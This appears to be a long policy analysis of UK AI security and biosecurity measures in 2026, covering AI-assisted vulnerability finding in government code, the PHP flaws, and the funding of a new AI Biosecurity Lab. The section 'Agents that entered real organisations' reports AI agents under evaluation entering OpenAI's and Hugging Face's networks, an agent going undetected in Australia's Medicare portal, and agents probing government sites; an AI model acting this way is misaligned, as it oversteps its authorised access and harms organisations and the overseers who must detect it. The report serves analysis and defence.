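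Trusted access gives defenders a head start only until a similar model is available without restrictions. AISI estimated that head start by testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the longer ranges. That puts it four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays the same, defenders will have roughly half a year after a restricted model's release to find and fix the flaws it can detect, before attackers can download a comparable model.

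Simulations leave out much of what makes real systems difficult, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to real flaws being found and fixed. AISI therefore also tried models on the cloud platform that its own researchers use. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks looking for settings that could let an intruder in. Using the models cost less than £1,000. Experts also had to separate the real problems from the noise, and their time probably cost more.

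### Agents that entered real organisations

In 2026, several companies and public bodies learned that AI agents had entered, or tried to enter, their systems without any criminal or hostile state directing them. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in July that models it was evaluating had taken actions inside its own network and Hugging Face's. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its account of what the models had done and whether they had affected anyone else. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research agreed to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. OpenAI released its own findings on 26 August.

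OpenAI's admission that its models reached another company's network is strong evidence that they did, because OpenAI had every reason to play the incident down. The outside reviewers' judgement of how much harm the models did deserves more weight than OpenAI's.

There is less evidence about an OpenAI agent's reported presence in the Medicare portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that frontier models had hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. The article quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that an OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal "took months to be detected and disclosed". It contains no statement from OpenAI or the Australian government, and Baker's remark does not show whether the agent saw or changed anyone's records. The article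 also links to a report in which Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, confirmed a case involving its platforms.

Other attempts failed. *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* (Abdullahi, 2026) described agents that researchers found probing government websites in both countries, and linked the attempts to automated searches for public data. The people who started those searches may have wanted only information. After the Hugging Face case, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited former American officials and security experts who said that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

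These cases complicate cyber defence, which usually starts by asking who would want to attack and why. An agent may enter a hospital's system only because it has to get through that system to finish an unrelated task. Baker argued that a duty to report such incidents will achieve little unless organisations also monitor agents while they run. The Medicare case, as she described it, supports her argument, since nobody can report an intrusion they have not noticed.

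### What the government's pilots found

The British government began using frontier models on its own code some months before the October package. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department that Burnham later abolished, held weekly hackathons where teams from different departments built and tested tools together. Specialists from the NCSC and AISI took part. The case study still lists the old department as a partner, so the hackathons probably took place before late July.

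The teams scanned only code that the government had already published. British departments publish new source code by default, which reduces duplicated work but also lets attackers read it. Published code has passed a review, so the teams could send it to an American AI company with little further checking. The pilot could therefore start quickly, but it left out the private code behind many older government systems.

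Over a month, nine organisations recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. That is about £32 per finding, excluding specialists' time. The worst findings would have let an outsider get round a log-in, see private data or run programs on a government machine. In one case, involving code behind an important digital service, a stranger could have hidden commands in a comment on a public project page, and an automated system would have run them. The intruder might then have obtained digital keys and tampered with the code.

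The number 407 is hard to interpret because the Government Cyber Coordination Centre did not publish how many findings were critical, high or low in severity. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. The centre gave no figure for false alarms, although the case study says that staff had to handle them and that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them. The centre also did not publish a comparison with conventional scanners on the same code, which would have shown how much the AI models added.

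The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Departments prioritised critical and high-risk weaknesses that they considered exploitable, and the case study does not report what happened to the rest. Muncaster went further and wrote that the more than 400 flaws "were subsequently patched".

By 12 October the official figure had grown. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited two pilots with helping to find and fix "over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities" and to detect possible threats. The summary at the top of the press release omits "potential", although a potential vulnerability may turn out to be harmless. The release links only to the case study with its 407 findings.

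In the week before the package, according to Stan, Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that AI models had found about 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Sina's *英国政府用AI对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出1300多个安全漏洞* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, gave the exact total as 1,352. Chapman's *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (2026) identified the programme as Project Dromos.

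| Figure | Given by | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 407 | Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Findings, some of them already known | Published code of nine organisations |
| More than 1,000 | Cabinet Office, 12 October | "Potential" vulnerabilities from two pilots | Government systems |
| 500 | Narayan, in the week before the package | Previously unknown flaws | Parts of the public sector |
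| 1,352 | Sina, 2 December | Security flaws | 18 departments |

The figures probably overlap, so they should not be added together. Project Dromos looks like the same programme at a later stage. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had announced a second phase with more departments and private code. Sina's example, a flaw that would let outsiders run malicious code in a system behind an important digital service, also closely resembles the worst case from the hackathons. The government has not confirmed the connection. Narayan's 500 could be the share of the larger total that was new to the departments, but this too is a guess.

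Outsiders kept finding problems in published government code after the hackathons. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported more than 100 serious flaws. Two days later, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) described leaked credentials and other weaknesses found by the security company ControlPlane, possibly in the same research. The hackathons covered nine organisations, so these flaws may have been in code that nobody had scanned. But experts also criticised Project Dromos for relying on occasional scans when attackers search around the clock. A scan cannot find flaws that a department introduces when it later changes its code.

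The government's other prominent figure is a fall in repair time from 50 days to eight, which Narayan said the central vulnerability-monitoring service had "helped" to bring about. It does not come from the AI pilots. In the passage that Muncaster quotes, Narayan did not say which kinds of weakness the figure covers or whether it is an average. It may still be the most useful number, because finding a flaw does not reduce the harm it can do until it is repaired. The hackathon teams reported that every finding still had to go through the normal process of review and repair, where people do most of the work. RUSI argued that AI tools add to the need for trained staff and secure programming and do not replace either.

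### The speech of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's plans at Imperial College London twelve days before the Treasury announced the money. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the situation with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, with just four inspectors at first. He concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws. The history supports this argument, though it was also convenient for a minister whose government was about to spend £415 million, mostly on such institutions.

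Narayan's main commitment on cyber defence was that three ministers would lead the "urgent use of frontier AI capabilities" to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do, protect essential systems and respond to new threats. The three are Narayan, Security Minister Dan Jarvis and Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister at the culture department. This partly reconnects AI and cyber policy, which the July reorganisation separated. But with three ministers in charge, it may be hard to tell who is responsible if a department leaves a known flaw unfixed. Jarvis will also run a wider programme against cyber attacks, and Narayan promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon".

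The government also started to prepare for incidents caused by AI agents. The culture department, the NCSC and AISI will work out how to contain them. The Cabinet Office said a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Officials will look at how organisations could report near misses as well as harm, partly through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

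Narayan said in the press release that AI companies should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He had no power to enforce this, but he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Most of the practical details were still undecided. Nine days later, a flaw in one of the web's most common programming languages tested how fast governments could react.

### The PHP flaws

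PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages before sending them to visitors' browsers. Volunteers maintain the language, which dates from the early 1990s and is free to use. According to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), PHP runs about 75 per cent of the websites whose language can be identified. These include sites built with WordPress and Drupal, two popular publishing systems.

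On Wednesday 21 October, the developers of PHP published urgent fixes for what the PHP Foundation called "two critical vulnerabilities" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *PHP security issues*). The flaws, which had been in the code for more than a decade, became public in the week before the package. The security company Calif had discovered them with the help of a large language model on 1 August and then worked on a fix for almost twelve weeks.

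OpenAI said that it had helped with the discovery. Calif is one of its partners in a programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, in which security engineers check AI models' findings before passing them to the maintainers of free software. Without these checks, volunteers could be overwhelmed by reports, many of them wrong. Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also found the flaw, using its own AI tool together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif and Wiz then coordinated with each other, OpenAI and the PHP developers.

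Two companies used AI to find the same old flaw in the same year, so a hostile group could have done the same, and one may have. On 17 October, four days before the announcement, a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws. AsiaOne reported that Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of them, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website. The attacker may have found the flaws independently. They may also have leaked, since more people knew about them by then, including the White House, which said it had heard on Friday 16 October.

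Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) reports that Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish government bodies took websites offline, but does not list Britain among them. The Dutch cyber security agency shut down its own site, Wikipedia's operator took some systems down, and the Internet Archive, a large online library, went offline briefly. The Dutch agency called its shutdown a precaution, and a site taken offline for repairs has not necessarily been hacked. In Britain, the NCSC worked with OpenAI to contain the flaws. Cyber security agencies around the world told website owners to update at once or go offline until they could.

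Many owners had to move to a newer version of PHP before they could install the repair. The internet monitoring company Censys found that about 1.5 million of 2.6 million servers reported a version for which no repair existed. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, said customers on its own servers were safe. The greater risk was to small organisations with little technical help, which often rent space on a shared server. On the first day, the security researcher Costin Raiu predicted the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet", and Amazon was already reporting that attackers were exploiting the flaws widely.

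AI was used both to discover the flaw and in the race that followed, because tools could easily work out the flaw from the published repair. Attacks were under way on the day of disclosure, so even the government's improved repair time of eight days would have left a website exposed for a week. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called the episode a "stark reminder" of the weaknesses that AI exposes. Larger organisations can take a site down within hours, but a small business or a parish council may not hear about the flaw until someone has exploited it.

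## The AI Biosecurity Lab and the £165 million biosecurity initiative

The National AI Biosecurity Initiative is the largest item in the October package, and most of its money will go to an organisation that is still being set up. Its two main tasks are to detect new pathogens early and to speed up vaccines and treatments. AI can help a lot with the first half of each task, reading genetic data and designing candidate medicines, but much less with proving that a vaccine is safe and works, which takes most of the development time.

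### How the £165 million divides

HM Treasury allotted £100 million to the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) and £65 million to biosurveillance and medical countermeasures for "priority pathogens". Biosurveillance is continuous monitoring for signs of disease in people, animals, plants or the environment. Medical countermeasures are vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests used against a biological threat.

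The purposes of the two sums overlap. The Treasury described the lab's work as detection and surveillance and put countermeasures under the £65 million, while the Cabinet Office said the lab would work on both. The most likely explanation is that the lab will develop new tools and the existing agencies will use the £65 million to run them alongside their own. The Cabinet Office said the initiative brings together the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the defence laboratory Dstl, the new lab and the life sciences industry, but did not say how the money would be divided among them.

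The Treasury's announcement does not list the priority pathogens either. The July progress report on biological security gives some idea of the government's approach. It describes plans for the UK to lead two research consortia for the World Health Organization (WHO), covering five priority families of pathogens. Planning by family makes sense because nobody knows which virus will cause the next outbreak, and work on one virus often carries over to its relatives.

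£65 million is a small budget for vaccine development, and it has to cover monitoring as well. Moderna began a late-stage trial of a bird flu vaccine in April 2026, and the international vaccine coalition CEPI had agreed to put up to $54 million (about £40 million) into it. The £65 million could fund laboratory work on several candidates and perhaps first trials in people, but someone else would have to pay to get them approved. It is unclear whether any of the £165 million overlaps with the £115 million for defences against AI threats that the Starmer government had already announced.

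The lab's own £100 million is a large increase on earlier schemes. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* competition, which closed in June 2026, offered up to £2 million for themes including new detection methods and AI for tests, treatments and vaccines. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes a closer comparison, the "AI for Science" programme, which is worth up to £137 million and also starts with drug discovery. The lab will get almost three quarters as much for biosecurity alone.

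### An independent non-profit

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities. The Cabinet Office wants it to recruit technical staff as AISI does, and to have "the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". Unlike the lab, AISI is part of a government department. An organisation outside government can accept donations more easily and can usually set its own pay, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff.

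Ministers intend philanthropic money to supplement the public grant, but named no donor at the launch. Donations could keep the lab going after the £100 million runs out. They could also influence its priorities, because some large donors in this field care most about engineered pandemics, while the health service needs help with ordinary infections every winter. The same detection equipment serves both purposes.

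Independence can also reduce public scrutiny. Freedom of information law covers companies that the public sector wholly owns, but it does not automatically cover an independent charity. The lab's legal form will therefore affect whether journalists and researchers can request its records. Some secrecy would be reasonable, since a list of pathogens that the lab cannot detect could help an attacker. But Parliament will need some way to check what the £100 million has bought.

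At launch, the government had not named a director, site or start date for the lab, or said how many years the £100 million would cover (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The funding would come to £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten. The Cabinet Office promised details of the advisory committee "in due course". The government does not appear to have provided any of this information by early December 2026.

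Six weeks is not long for a new organisation to find a director, so the delay is not yet a sign of trouble. The lack of a site matters more. Analysing data requires offices and computing power, but a lab that tests its own vaccine candidates also needs wet laboratories, and work on dangerous pathogens needs high-security ones. The government's new high-security buildings are years from completion, so the lab will probably have to rely on partners for work on dangerous pathogens at first. The Cabinet Office lists the national biosecurity centres among the organisations it will support.

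The lab will also need data it does not own, much of it from NHS patients. The July report told departments to share data "by default" unless they had a good reason not to, such as data protection law. An independent body will probably need its own agreements, particularly if it processes patients' samples with models run by American companies. The same report warned of "poisoning attacks", in which someone corrupts the data a biological AI model learns from. A lab that collects data from many partners will have to check its data for this kind of tampering.

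### Detecting an organism nobody is looking for

Metagenomics, which some NHS hospitals already use, can find an organism that doctors haven't thought to test for. For a patient with severe pneumonia, for example, technicians extract the genetic material from a sample of lung fluid. Most of this material is usually the patient's own. A sequencing machine reads it as millions of short fragments, called reads. Software removes the human reads and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. For most patients, the analysis can end with a list of microbes and the number of reads from each.

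Sequencing reads from a new organism may not closely match anything in the database. Software joins overlapping reads into longer sequences and predicts which proteins they encode. Proteins usually evolve more slowly than the genetic sequences that encode them, so a new virus may have recognisable proteins even if its genes look unfamiliar. AI models trained on large collections of genomes can also estimate what kind of organism a sequence comes from when the database contains no close relative. An analyst then decides whether the result warrants a second test.

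Software can also look for signs that someone has altered an organism, such as genetic material from species that do not normally exchange genes. The British government reported in July that it had commissioned £1.5 million of research into microbial forensics, and that it had become better at telling whether an organism had been grown in a laboratory. It had also worked with Canada's public health agency to run a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering, which was meant to establish a baseline. The government published no success rate for the exercise.

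Wastewater is harder to work with than a patient's sample because the pathogen is far more diluted. If one read in ten million came from a new virus, a run of 100 million reads would contain about ten from that virus. A lab can improve its chances of detecting the virus by paying for more reads or by writing software that recognises it from fewer. AIBL is well suited to writing such software. Britain has monitored wastewater for polio since 2014, and the July plan would extend wastewater sampling across towns, transport and hospitals.

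British results so far come mainly from hospitals. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a national platform run by the UK Health Security Agency received about 900 samples and found a microbe suspected of causing disease in more than 90 per cent of them. This is useful to doctors choosing a treatment, but it is weaker evidence that the test would work for early warning, because hospitals use it on people who are already seriously ill, usually with a known disease. An early-warning system has to detect a new microbe in one sample among thousands that contain nothing new.

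Agencies already use AI for parts of this work. The UK Health Security Agency has tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict whether strains of bird flu could jump to humans. These tools are specialised, and general models could do the work around them, such as running the analysis, comparing a strange result with earlier samples and searching the scientific literature.

### Why false alarms multiply

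Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. In the winter pilot, eight hospital sites sent about 900 samples in six months. The government plans to have 30 sites, which would send about 6,750 samples a year at the same rate per site.

Assume that one of those samples contains a dangerous new pathogen, that the software would flag it 95 per cent of the time, and that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. These rates are invented for the example. The share of alarms that are real is then

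share = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the chance of flagging a truly dangerous sample (0.95), f is the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one (0.01) and p is the proportion of samples that are dangerous (1 in 6,750). The answer is about 1.4 per cent. Analysts would investigate some 67 false alarms in the year for, at best, one real one.

| Samples, one of them dangerous | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Alarms that are real | False alarms at a 0.1% error rate | Alarms that are real |
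|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (the winter pilot) | 9 | 10% | 1 | 51% |
| 6,750 (30 sites all year) | 67 | 1.4% | 7 | 12% |
| 100,000 (a much larger network) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |

Sixty-seven false alarms a year is little more than one a week, which a small team could handle. A network that also covered wastewater, air and farm animals might process 100,000 samples a year and produce four false alarms every working day. Staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms may stop taking new alarms seriously.

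A second test that wrongly confirms only one in 100 false alarms would reduce the 30-site network's confirmed false alarms to about one every 18 months. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. Laboratory chemicals often contain traces of bacterial DNA, for instance, and a second test that uses the same contaminated batch could produce the same false alarm.

Analysts can also wait to see whether the same unknown sequence turns up again. A spreading infection will eventually produce the same sequence in two cities, which random errors rarely do. But waiting uses up the time gained by early detection. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many infections.

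AI could be most useful in sorting the alarms. An agent could check each flagged sequence against known contaminants and recent samples from the same site, and give an analyst a short summary within minutes. But it could also dismiss a real case. AIBL will have to decide how many false alarms it can accept to avoid missing an outbreak, and it should publish error rates once it has them. The number of samples processed is easier to report but would be a poor measure of how well the system works.

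### From a target to an approved vaccine

AI has changed the early stages of vaccine and drug development much more than the late ones.

| Step | What happens | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Researchers pick a part of the pathogen to attack, often a protein on its surface | Much faster: models predict the protein's shape |
| Design a candidate | They design a molecule that blocks the target or trains the immune system to recognise it | Much faster: models propose and rank many designs |
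| Test in the laboratory and in animals | They make the best designs and check that they work and are not toxic | Somewhat faster: fewer poor designs to make, but cells and animals respond at their own pace |
| Test in people | Trials establish safety, dose and effect, usually in three phases | Little change: AI can help to find volunteers and analyse results |
| Approve | A regulator examines the evidence and the manufacturing | Little change: AI can help to prepare and check documents |
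| Manufacture | Factories make and check enough doses | Little change: some help with planning and quality control |

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* describes a shift from predicting known proteins to designing new ones, which continued in 2026 with work such as Anthropic's protein campaign. The strongest British example is the coronavirus vaccine that a Cambridge team designed with AI. It is meant to protect against a whole family of viruses, including mutated ones, and the team wants to do the same for influenza and for haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. This goal is ambitious because biological models still predict viral mutations poorly.

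Designing a vaccine faster can save little time in an emergency. Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, without today's AI, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. A perfect AI designer would therefore have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, eleven months after it was designed, and testing and building up production took almost all of that time.

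Trials are slow for reasons that better software does not remove. The immune system takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, and rare side effects appear only when many people receive it. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial has to vaccinate about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Moderna's bird flu trial will involve around 4,000 adults, three quarters of them at 26 sites in Britain.

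AI models could save more time on treatments than on vaccines. Messenger RNA vaccines, such as Moderna's, are unusually quick to design because the manufacturer can keep the method and change the genetic message. Antibodies and antiviral drugs often take much longer to discover, so a model that finds a good candidate in weeks could save months or years, although the candidate would still need trials.

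Developers can save more time by doing the slow work before an outbreak. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that Britain supports, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, but an ordinary sequence of trials takes longer than that. A vaccine that covers a whole family of viruses could go through its early trials between outbreaks, and developers could then adapt it when a new virus in that family appears. AI-designed vaccines like the one from Cambridge are most valuable for this kind of preparation.

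Preparation also depends on funding. In May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The outbreak prompted urgent calls for vaccine proposals, although scientists had identified the virus in 2007. Britain then committed up to £5 million for research into treatments and rapid tests. Companies have little commercial reason to take a vaccine for a rare disease through expensive trials. Even if AIBL produces good designs for such diseases, they will not leave the laboratory unless someone funds the next step.

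### The MHRA and medicines designed by AI

The lab will work with the MHRA, the medicines regulator, to prepare for health emergencies and to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines", according to the Cabinet Office. The MHRA authorises trials in people as well as finished products.

An AI-designed vaccine has to meet the same standards of quality, safety and effectiveness as any other, but the use of AI raises some new questions. If a model predicts that a molecule is not toxic, the MHRA has to decide whether that prediction can replace an animal test or only help to choose which tests to run. It would need to know how often the model had been right about similar molecules. It would also need to know whether the model was trained on those molecules, because a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that it will be right about a new kind of protein.

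Manufacturers regularly change the strains in influenza vaccines without repeating every large trial, because regulators know the method well. An AI system might redesign a vaccine for each new variant within hours. The MHRA would also have to decide how different a new version can be before it counts as a new medicine. Settling this in advance could save more time in an outbreak than further improvements in vaccine design.

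The agency moved quickly during the pandemic by examining data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. It authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 2 December 2020, but only after large trials had produced the data.

The lab's role creates a possible conflict of interest. AIBL will have the technical knowledge that the MHRA needs to write sensible rules, but it will also want its own candidates to pass. Regulators often consult developers, so the arrangement is not unusual. The arrangement would be safer if the MHRA also consulted scientists with no stake in the lab, and if the lab's advice on regulation were public.

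### The "world's first" claim

The Cabinet Office calls AIBL "the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation". Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend because several organisations already work on AI and biosecurity.

One of them is in the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement with a closing date of 6 September 2026, shows that AISI already had a chemical and biological team and was recruiting specialists in biological models. But AISI covers many other risks, and its main job is to study what AI models can do. Britain also has the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank that works on biosecurity policy. UK Parliament published evidence that one of the centre's advisers gave to an inquiry into engineering biology, alongside the head of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety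 Initiative for Science, a Geneva-based organisation that helps DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Neither of these two organisations mainly develops AI.

The American examples are closer. Besides testing AI models, SecureBio sequences wastewater to look for unknown pathogens, which is very similar to the lab's first task. Two start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, announced funding in late 2025 to build biological defences with AI, and OpenAI invested in both. Both are companies, but they fit the ordinary meaning of "dedicated AI biosecurity organisations". CEPI, based in Norway, also supports the use of AI in vaccine design, as part of much broader work on epidemics.

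The claim is more plausible in a narrow sense. AIBL is probably the first non-profit that a national government has founded specifically to build biological defences with frontier AI, and it combines detection with countermeasures. This is uncertain because governments keep some of their biodefence work secret. Being first has limited value. SecureBio has several years' experience with the problems AIBL is about to face, and AIBL would do well to learn from it.

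### What biosecurity researchers have asked for

Biosecurity researchers had set out their priorities before the lab's launch, and its first two tasks meet only some of them. Eleven days earlier, *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argued that AI helps attackers much faster than defenders, because biological AI tools and laboratory assistance can improve at the speed of computing, while defence depends on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. The paper divides defence into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat.

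AIBL will first work on detection and on combating outbreaks with vaccines and treatments. It will do little at first to delay an attacker, for example by screening DNA orders, or to help people withstand an outbreak with protective equipment and clean indoor air. Other parts of government are responsible for some of this. The July report promised a decision on compulsory DNA screening and new stocks of protective equipment, and the £2 million competition invited ideas for protection without medicines. These efforts either cost little compared with the lab or are at an early stage. One advantage of masks and air filters is that they can work against an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it.

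Scharfman and Strahle's argument about speed is convincing for manufacturing and trials, but less so for detection. Once a hospital has a sequencing machine, better software can improve its results without new buildings. The £100 million could therefore improve detection first, if the £65 million or other budgets pay for enough samples.

The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* asked ministers in Starmer's government for wastewater monitoring at airports, strong safeguards on DNA synthesis and laboratories that could respond quickly to new threats. The planned expansion of wastewater sampling to transport sites would partly meet the first request. An AI lab makes such monitoring more useful but does not replace it, because software cannot detect a pathogen where nobody takes samples.

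*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that governments concentrate on deliberate misuse and pay too little attention to accidents. AI will probably lead to more biological experiments by more people, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety procedures. Most of these people will mean no harm, so safeguards that look for bad intentions could miss them.

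This applies to AIBL as well, since it exists partly to speed up laboratory work. If its models produce many more candidates, its partners will run many more experiments, and those on live pathogens carry some risk. The Biological Security Strategy covers accidents, and the lab's detection work should help with them too, because sequencing can find an escaped virus as readily as one released deliberately. Preventing escapes depends on training, equipment and inspection, which are not among the lab's first tasks.

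## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research promised

OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) up to £200 million between them, mostly as prepaid credits for using their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds biological AI models, offered expertise and access without naming a sum. None of the four promised cash. Their models could be very useful to the lab, but the £200 million is a poor measure of how useful, because a new organisation will struggle to use that many credits and cannot pay salaries with them.

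### The wording of the commitments

The most detailed terms come from the Cabinet Office.

| Company | Stated value | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100m | Compute (computing power) and model credits; trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m | Model credits, trusted access to models, dedicated technical support |
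| Google DeepMind | None | Research collaborations with its scientists and biosecurity experts; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research | None | Access to its biological AI models and other capabilities; technical expertise |

OpenAI promised a fixed £100 million, while Anthropic promised up to £100 million, with no minimum. Read strictly, the two promises guarantee £100 million and could total £200 million. It is unclear whether Anthropic's technical support counts towards its £100 million. If it does, the lab will get fewer credits, though it might be happy to exchange some for an engineer's time.

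HM Treasury described the whole £200 million as "AI model credits", which leaves out OpenAI's compute and Anthropic's support. The Cabinet Office's description is more specific, so it is probably more accurate. The difference could matter to the lab because model credits can only be used on the supplier's own models, while compute can in principle run anyone's software, including free biological models. The Cabinet Office did not say how OpenAI's £100 million is split between credits and compute, or whether the lab may use the compute for other developers' models. It also added the companies' promises to the public grant and presented the lab as backed by "up to £300mn", although only a third of that is money.

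OpenAI, Anthropic and Basecamp Research do not appear to have published their own statements about the lab as of early December 2026. OpenAI's description of the Rosalind programme predates the lab by five months and does not mention it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the government's summary of what these companies agreed to.

Google DeepMind's promise of access is the weakest of the four, since "will look to provide" commits it only to trying. But its offer of scientists may be worth more than the wording suggests, because AIBL needs people who understand both AI and biology. Such people are scarce, and Google DeepMind employs many of them in London, including the developers of AlphaFold.

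Basecamp Research is much smaller and more specialised. It trained its EDEN models on a database of more than a million species, built from microbial samples it collected around the world. According to The Decoder's *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI-generated drug candidates*, the largest model has 28 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its initial training used no human, laboratory or clinical data. A model trained on microbial data might help with detection as well as drug design, because many of the unfamiliar sequences in a wastewater sample come from harmless, uncatalogued microbes.

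Basecamp's published results concern treatments. In a June press release, AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, the company reported that 97 per cent of the antibiotic peptides (short chains of protein building blocks) that EDEN designed worked in laboratory tests against bacteria on a World Health Organization priority list. Its chief executive, Glen Gowers, said researchers could now design successful antibiotics "in minutes, not years". The laboratory result is impressive, but the peptides still have to go through trials in people, which are slower.

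The same press release announced that scientists could use EDEN through Anthropic's Claude. Some of what Basecamp promised the lab may therefore already be available through Anthropic, another of the lab's partners.

### What a credit is worth

A customer with credits uses a model as usual, and the supplier deducts the price of each use from the balance. Credits of £100 million therefore cover use that would have cost the lab £100 million at the supplier's prices. Providing that use usually costs the supplier less, because prices also help to pay for research, training and profit, while serving one more customer requires only some extra computing.

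If this computing cost 40p for every £1 of list price (an invented figure), Anthropic's £100 million of credits would cost the company £40 million, or £20 million if the lab used only half of them. The cost could be much closer to the list price if Anthropic were short of computing capacity and had to turn away paying customers to serve the lab.

A published grant is a simpler guide to what £100 million buys than the price of a single query, which depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was offering scientists up to $30,000 in credits per project, for as many as 50 projects running from September to December 2026, with an initial emphasis on biology. At $1.35 to the pound, Anthropic's £100 million, half of the £200 million total, would pay for 4,500 such projects at the full $30,000. Since each lasts three months,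 the lab could keep about 280 of them going at once for four years. If it employed 100 scientists, each would have to run nearly three at a time.

Other grants have been similarly small. Anthropic gave four Australian research institutions a total of AUD$3 million (about £1.5 million) in credits. AIBL could use credits faster than these comparisons suggest if it ran large numbers of AI agents on genetic data day and night, but it would have to design its research around them and check their output.

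Credits buy more work as prices fall. If the price of an answer of a given quality halved every year, and the lab spent £25 million in credits in each of four years, the fourth year's credits would buy eight times as much work as the first year's. All four years' credits would buy work worth £375 million at first-year prices. But a lab whose needs grew more slowly than prices fell would have credits it could not use. By then it could also buy the same work cheaply with its own money, so the gift would matter less.

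This makes the expiry date important, and the government has not published one. Credits that lasted ten years would let the lab wait for better and cheaper models. If they expired after a year, most would probably go unused while the lab was still being set up. Parliament would learn more from a public schedule of how many credits the lab receives each year, and whether it can carry them over, than from the total.

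The lab cannot use credits to pay scientists, rent laboratories or buy sequencing machines. Credits can free cash for these purposes, but only as much as the lab would otherwise have spent on AI models. If it had planned to spend £10 million on them, the promised credits save it £10 million, and the remaining £190 million in credits pays for AI work it would not otherwise have bought. Some of this extra work may be valuable, but it is unlikely that all of it is worth the list price to the lab.

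Scientific American reported that OpenAI committed a total of $1 million in cash to a set of biosecurity grants and separately offered each recipient up to the same amount in credits. OpenAI acknowledged in its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. For AIBL, all of these have to come from the £100 million public grant, donations or partners. Employing 150 people at £100,000 each, for example, would cost £15 million a year, before any spending on equipment.

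### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

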